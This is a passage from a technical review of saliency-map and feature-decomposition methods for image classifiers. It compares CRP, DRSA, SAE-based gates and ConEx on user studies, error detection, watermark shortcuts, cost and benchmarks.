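| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Integrated Gradients barely helped, since guessing would give 50%. SHAP and relevance propagation scored between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. When the network had ignored the border, people using Grad-CAM still thought it had used the border almost half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time with CRP.

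The participants' impressions were a poor guide to how well they did. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident (about 77%), just ahead of the CRP group (76%). People found the detailed heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation the clearest and CRP the least clear. Studies that only collect ratings should therefore be read with caution, because ratings measure how convincing a map is, and the border study suggests that a convincing map can be useless. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) collected such ratings from 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who each rated 60 heatmaps on whether they gave enough information and inspired trust in the classification.

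The border study is good evidence that CRP helps, but it doesn't show which part of CRP helped. The CRP group saw example images as well as component maps, and a single heatmap with well-chosen examples might have helped nearly as much. The participants also knew in advance which cue to look for, whereas an analyst usually has to discover it.

Researchers can also measure understanding by asking people to predict the network's output. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. While studying, some saw explanations, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of what stands out visually in each image, which contained no information about the network. The control group predicted less accurately than the people who saw no explanation, so an uninformative map can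 be worse than none. Component maps of features that barely affect the score could also make people's predictions worse.

### Catching wrong predictions

Medical image classifiers often show a heatmap beside each prediction, on the assumption that the reader will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested, without human readers, whether saliency maps contain any sign of such errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

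For each flagged finding, they measured how strongly the Grad-CAM map was concentrated on the chest. They added this measurement to an error detector that already used the network's confidence and how stable its output was under small changes to the image. This changed the detector's score by between −0.023 and +0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest fall was for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The detector had learned from the training hospital that, at a given level of confidence, this network made slightly more errors when its maps were more concentrated, but the relationship was reversed in Hanoi.

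Confidence alone was more useful than the concentration of the maps. Keeping the half of the convolutional network's flags with the highest confidence lowered the rate of false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%.

Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in networks that end with averaging and a linear layer, a class activation map only divides the class score among image locations, so it isn't independent evidence about whether the score is right. Splitting the map by feature divides the same score further. Wrong predictions might still rely on different features from correct ones, but they measured only where the attribution fell, so their results can't show whether this happens.

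### Finding a watermark

Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG-16 learned to use it as evidence for the class "carton". Chormai and colleagues used this known fault to test DRSA, which divides a layer into subspaces that carry the attribution. They learned four subspaces from carton photographs and looked at the component maps of a few examples. In photographs with a prominent watermark, only the fourth subspace's map marked the characters.

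They then used the fourth subspace's share to sort photographs by whether the network relied on the watermark. This scored 0.909, where 0.5 is chance. SpRAy, an existing method that groups similar heatmaps, was applied to the ordinary relevance maps, and its best group scored 0.842. The ordinary maps therefore contained most of the information needed to find this watermark. Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when an artefact appears in different places, because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position.

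The split also offers a way to correct the prediction. The researchers subtracted the watermark subspace's share from the carton logit, but only the part above the subspace's average share for carton images:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\ R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\big)$$

If the average share is 2, the logit falls by 3 for an image with a share of 5 and stays the same for an image with a share of 1. This threshold is necessary because the subspace also contains some legitimate evidence.

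To test the correction, they took photographs of cartons and four classes that the network confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes, and pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the non-carton images. The network's accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%, and the correction raised it by 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points but required making those images first. DRSA didn't need labels showing which photographs had watermarks, but a person still had to recognise which subspace was at fault.

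In another case, the discovery began with the ordinary map. Achtibat and colleagues saw a bright horizontal band over a watermark in the relevance map for a photograph of a safe. They ranked the channels by their relevance within the band and looked at example images, which showed that the leading channels detected written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another showed that they supported the prediction, but that the network could still recognise the safe without them. Through the example images, the researchers also found other classes with watermarks, including the whistles and mops mentioned earlier.

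In both cases the watermark and the object covered different pixels, so a careful reader could have found the watermark in an ordinary map. The split made it easier to tell what the network had detected there, how much it mattered and which other classes were affected. If an artefact such as a colour tint covers the same pixels as the object, the ordinary map could look normal.

### A falsified heatmap

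A split can also help when someone has tampered with the explanation. In the Tibetan terrier experiment described earlier, the altered photographs kept nearly the same output and total relevance, so neither the prediction nor a check of the sum would have revealed the false heatmap. The map of the first PRCA component stayed closer to the original. Chormai and colleagues had learned its direction from unaltered photographs, so the attack could change the activations and responses along that direction but not the direction itself.

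This result is promising but not yet a defence, because the experiment covered only one class and one network, and the attack targeted only the ordinary map. Someone who knew that an analyst would look at the PRCA component could try to falsify that too. According to earlier work that Chormai and colleagues cite, replacing each ReLU with a smoother function also makes a heatmap harder to manipulate, with no need to split it.

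### Using features to improve a single map

Features can also help compute a better saliency map without appearing in it. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) builds on TransMM, an attribution method for vision transformers. TransMM multiplies each attention weight by the target's gradient with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages the results across the attention heads in each layer. It then combines the layers to give each image patch a score.

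Šula's method, Feature-Gradient Attribution, adjusts the attention maps in three layers before TransMM combines them:

1. Run an SAE on the activation of each patch $t$ to get the latent activations $f_{t,k}$.
2. Multiply each latent's activation by the target's gradient along its direction $v_k$, and add up the products:

$$s_t = \sum_k f_{t,k}\,(v_k^\top g_t)$$

3. Subtract the median score of all patches and divide by a robust measure of their spread, which gives $\hat{s}_t$.
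4. Convert the result into a multiplier, or gate:

$$w_t = c_{\max}^{\,\tanh(\kappa \hat{s}_t)}$$

5. Multiply the attention that other tokens pay to patch $t$ by $w_t$, and continue with TransMM.

The settings $\kappa$ and $c_{\max}$ control how strongly the gates act. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $c_{\max} = 10$, the gates leave the attention of a patch with the median score unchanged. They multiply attention by 5.8 for a patch with $\hat{s}_t = 2$ and by 0.17 for a patch with $\hat{s}_t = -2$.

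Šula tested the maps on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches with the image's average value and compares the drop in the logit with the sum of the patches' scores. SaCo removes groups of patches one group at a time and checks whether groups with higher scores have larger effects. Higher is better on both. As a control, Šula randomly reassigned the SAE's directions to different latents:

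| Images and measure | TransMM | With gates | With shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy, SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| ImageNet, SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Chest X-rays, faithfulness correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy, faithfulness correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet, faithfulness correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

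The gates improved SaCo by 10.5–34.8% and faithfulness correlation by 9.7–43.0%. They also improved patch-flipping by 1.8–10.8%, but the smallest of these gains, on endoscopy images, was not statistically significant.

The gains may not require an SAE, although Šula concludes from the shuffled control that they depend on the meanings of the SAE's features. Step 2 adds up the shares of all latents, and this sum equals the patch's whole activation multiplied by the gradient, apart from the SAE's constant and error term. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, a gate computed without any SAE could therefore be nearly the same. Shuffling the directions destroys both this equality and the features' meanings, so the control can't show which of them the gains depend on. Šula also tested gates based only on activations or only on gradients, which did worse overall, but the decisive comparison would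 be with a plain gradient × activation gate.

The individual latents help explain what the gates did. A latent for faces often reduced the scores of faces in photographs of academic gowns. Another responded to fur and wrongly reduced the scores of a giant panda's coat. A third reduced the scores of patches with watermarks. The gates change only the map, so they can't stop the network from using a watermark, though Šula suggests that this latent probably kept it from doing so.

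*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds a single map out of named concepts. A language model generates visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. Each concept's direction is the network's average activation for segments that show the concept minus its average for segments of other concepts. For a new image, *ConEx* multiplies a map of where each concept is present by a relevance map for the class. It then weights each concept's map by how much the class probability falls when it blanks out the concept's region, and adds the weighted maps.

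On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx's final map had an insertion score of 59.11, compared with 54.81 for Grad-CAM and 58.03 for the best other method (higher is better). Its deletion score was 8.49, compared with 12.74 for Grad-CAM and 9.53 for the best other method (lower is better). The deletion score may be low partly because ConEx already uses a deletion test to set its concept weights. ConEx is also not strictly a split, because its concept maps don't add up to the class score.

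In a study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 participants saw images with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% and 34.32% with two earlier concept methods. The study did not include an ordinary saliency map, so it doesn't show whether ConEx explains a decision better than a saliency map does.

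Starting from names is a serious drawback when looking for spurious cues. A language model asked to describe a carton is unlikely to suggest "watermark in Chinese characters". If no concept covers the watermark, the multiplication would tend to remove it from the map even if the network relied on it. Elisha and colleagues present excluding spurious correlations as a strength, but a map meant for auditing a network should show them.

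### What a split costs

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed 13 saliency methods on eight networks. The first two rows below are average times from that paper. The other rows repeat timings given earlier for different networks and hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Explanation | Time for one image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 seconds | None |
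| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 seconds | None |
| CRP, a few channels | Under 1 second | Collecting example images |
| CRP, all 512 channels of a layer | 8–12 seconds | Collecting example images |
| DRSA, four subspaces | Four masked backward passes | About 10 minutes of search for a layer |
| SAE latents in an image generator | Up to 40 minutes for one graph | Training the dictionaries |

Computing time is therefore hardly an obstacle for a few channels. SAEs take more computing resources because each layer needs its own. Šula's SAEs had 49,152 latents per layer, and the method has to keep three SAEs in memory at once.

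Reading the result takes longer than computing it. Even the 58 channels that held most of VGG-16's positive relevance are far more than most people will examine for one photograph. Showing only the largest few can reverse a reader's impression. In the small network at the start, the first feature's share of 4 looks like strong support until the reader sees the second feature's −3. A simple remedy is to add a map of everything left out, made by subtracting the displayed maps from the ordinary map, and to print its total beside it.

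A feature's name can mislead even when its example images look coherent. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, one latent responded mainly to rear landing gear. Calling it "landing gear" would hide that its top examples all came from the Boeing 737 and that it sometimes responded to the engine area instead. Another latent responded to the wings and the area around the engines, but only on the Boeing 747. Naming either latent after a part would suggest that it detects that part on any aircraft, when it may partly encode the aircraft type. An ordinary heatmap doesn't name features, so it avoids this error, although readers may supply their own names.

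A split also requires access to the network's activations and gradients. Methods such as RISE and LIME cover parts of an image and record how the output changes, so they can produce a saliency map for a model available only through a website or programming interface. Even with full access, a split based on relevance propagation may need rules that no one has worked out yet. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of their seven transformers, because the released software has no rules for the kinds of attention in the other six.

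### When one map is enough

If the question is only where the evidence lies, a single map is often sufficient, but the right method depends on the network. Nishankar and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and seven transformers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object, and how much of the map's total brightness fell on the object itself. These are the results for Grad-CAM on four of the networks:

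| Network | Brightest point inside the box | Brightness on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% |

Grad-CAM is fast and a reasonable first choice for the first three networks, but it fails on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention called linear attention. On that network, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, put the brightest point inside the box 92% of the time. The outline of a heatmap shouldn't be trusted, since even good maps placed about half their brightness outside the box (second column). Some of that brightness may be correct, because a network can use the background.

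A method's success on one network doesn't reliably predict its success on another. The rankings of the methods on the eight networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Faithfulness correlation couldn't distinguish the methods at all in this benchmark, although it did in Šula's tests. One likely reason is that Nishankar and colleagues changed only 224 values at a time, while Šula replaced 20 whole patches, which affects the output much more.

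Benchmarks also don't show whether a map explains what its reader wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes this criticism, and it applies to a split too. In the earlier sports car example, splitting the map for "sports car" alone into features wouldn't explain why the network preferred that class to "convertible".

It makes sense to start with a single map and look at what lies under its bright areas. If a bright area falls on a border, a watermark or an empty background, the map has probably already shown the problem, and covering that area will confirm it. If a bright area contains several plausible cues, such as the colour and texture of a bird's head, the next step is to rank the channels by relevance within that area and draw maps for the top few.
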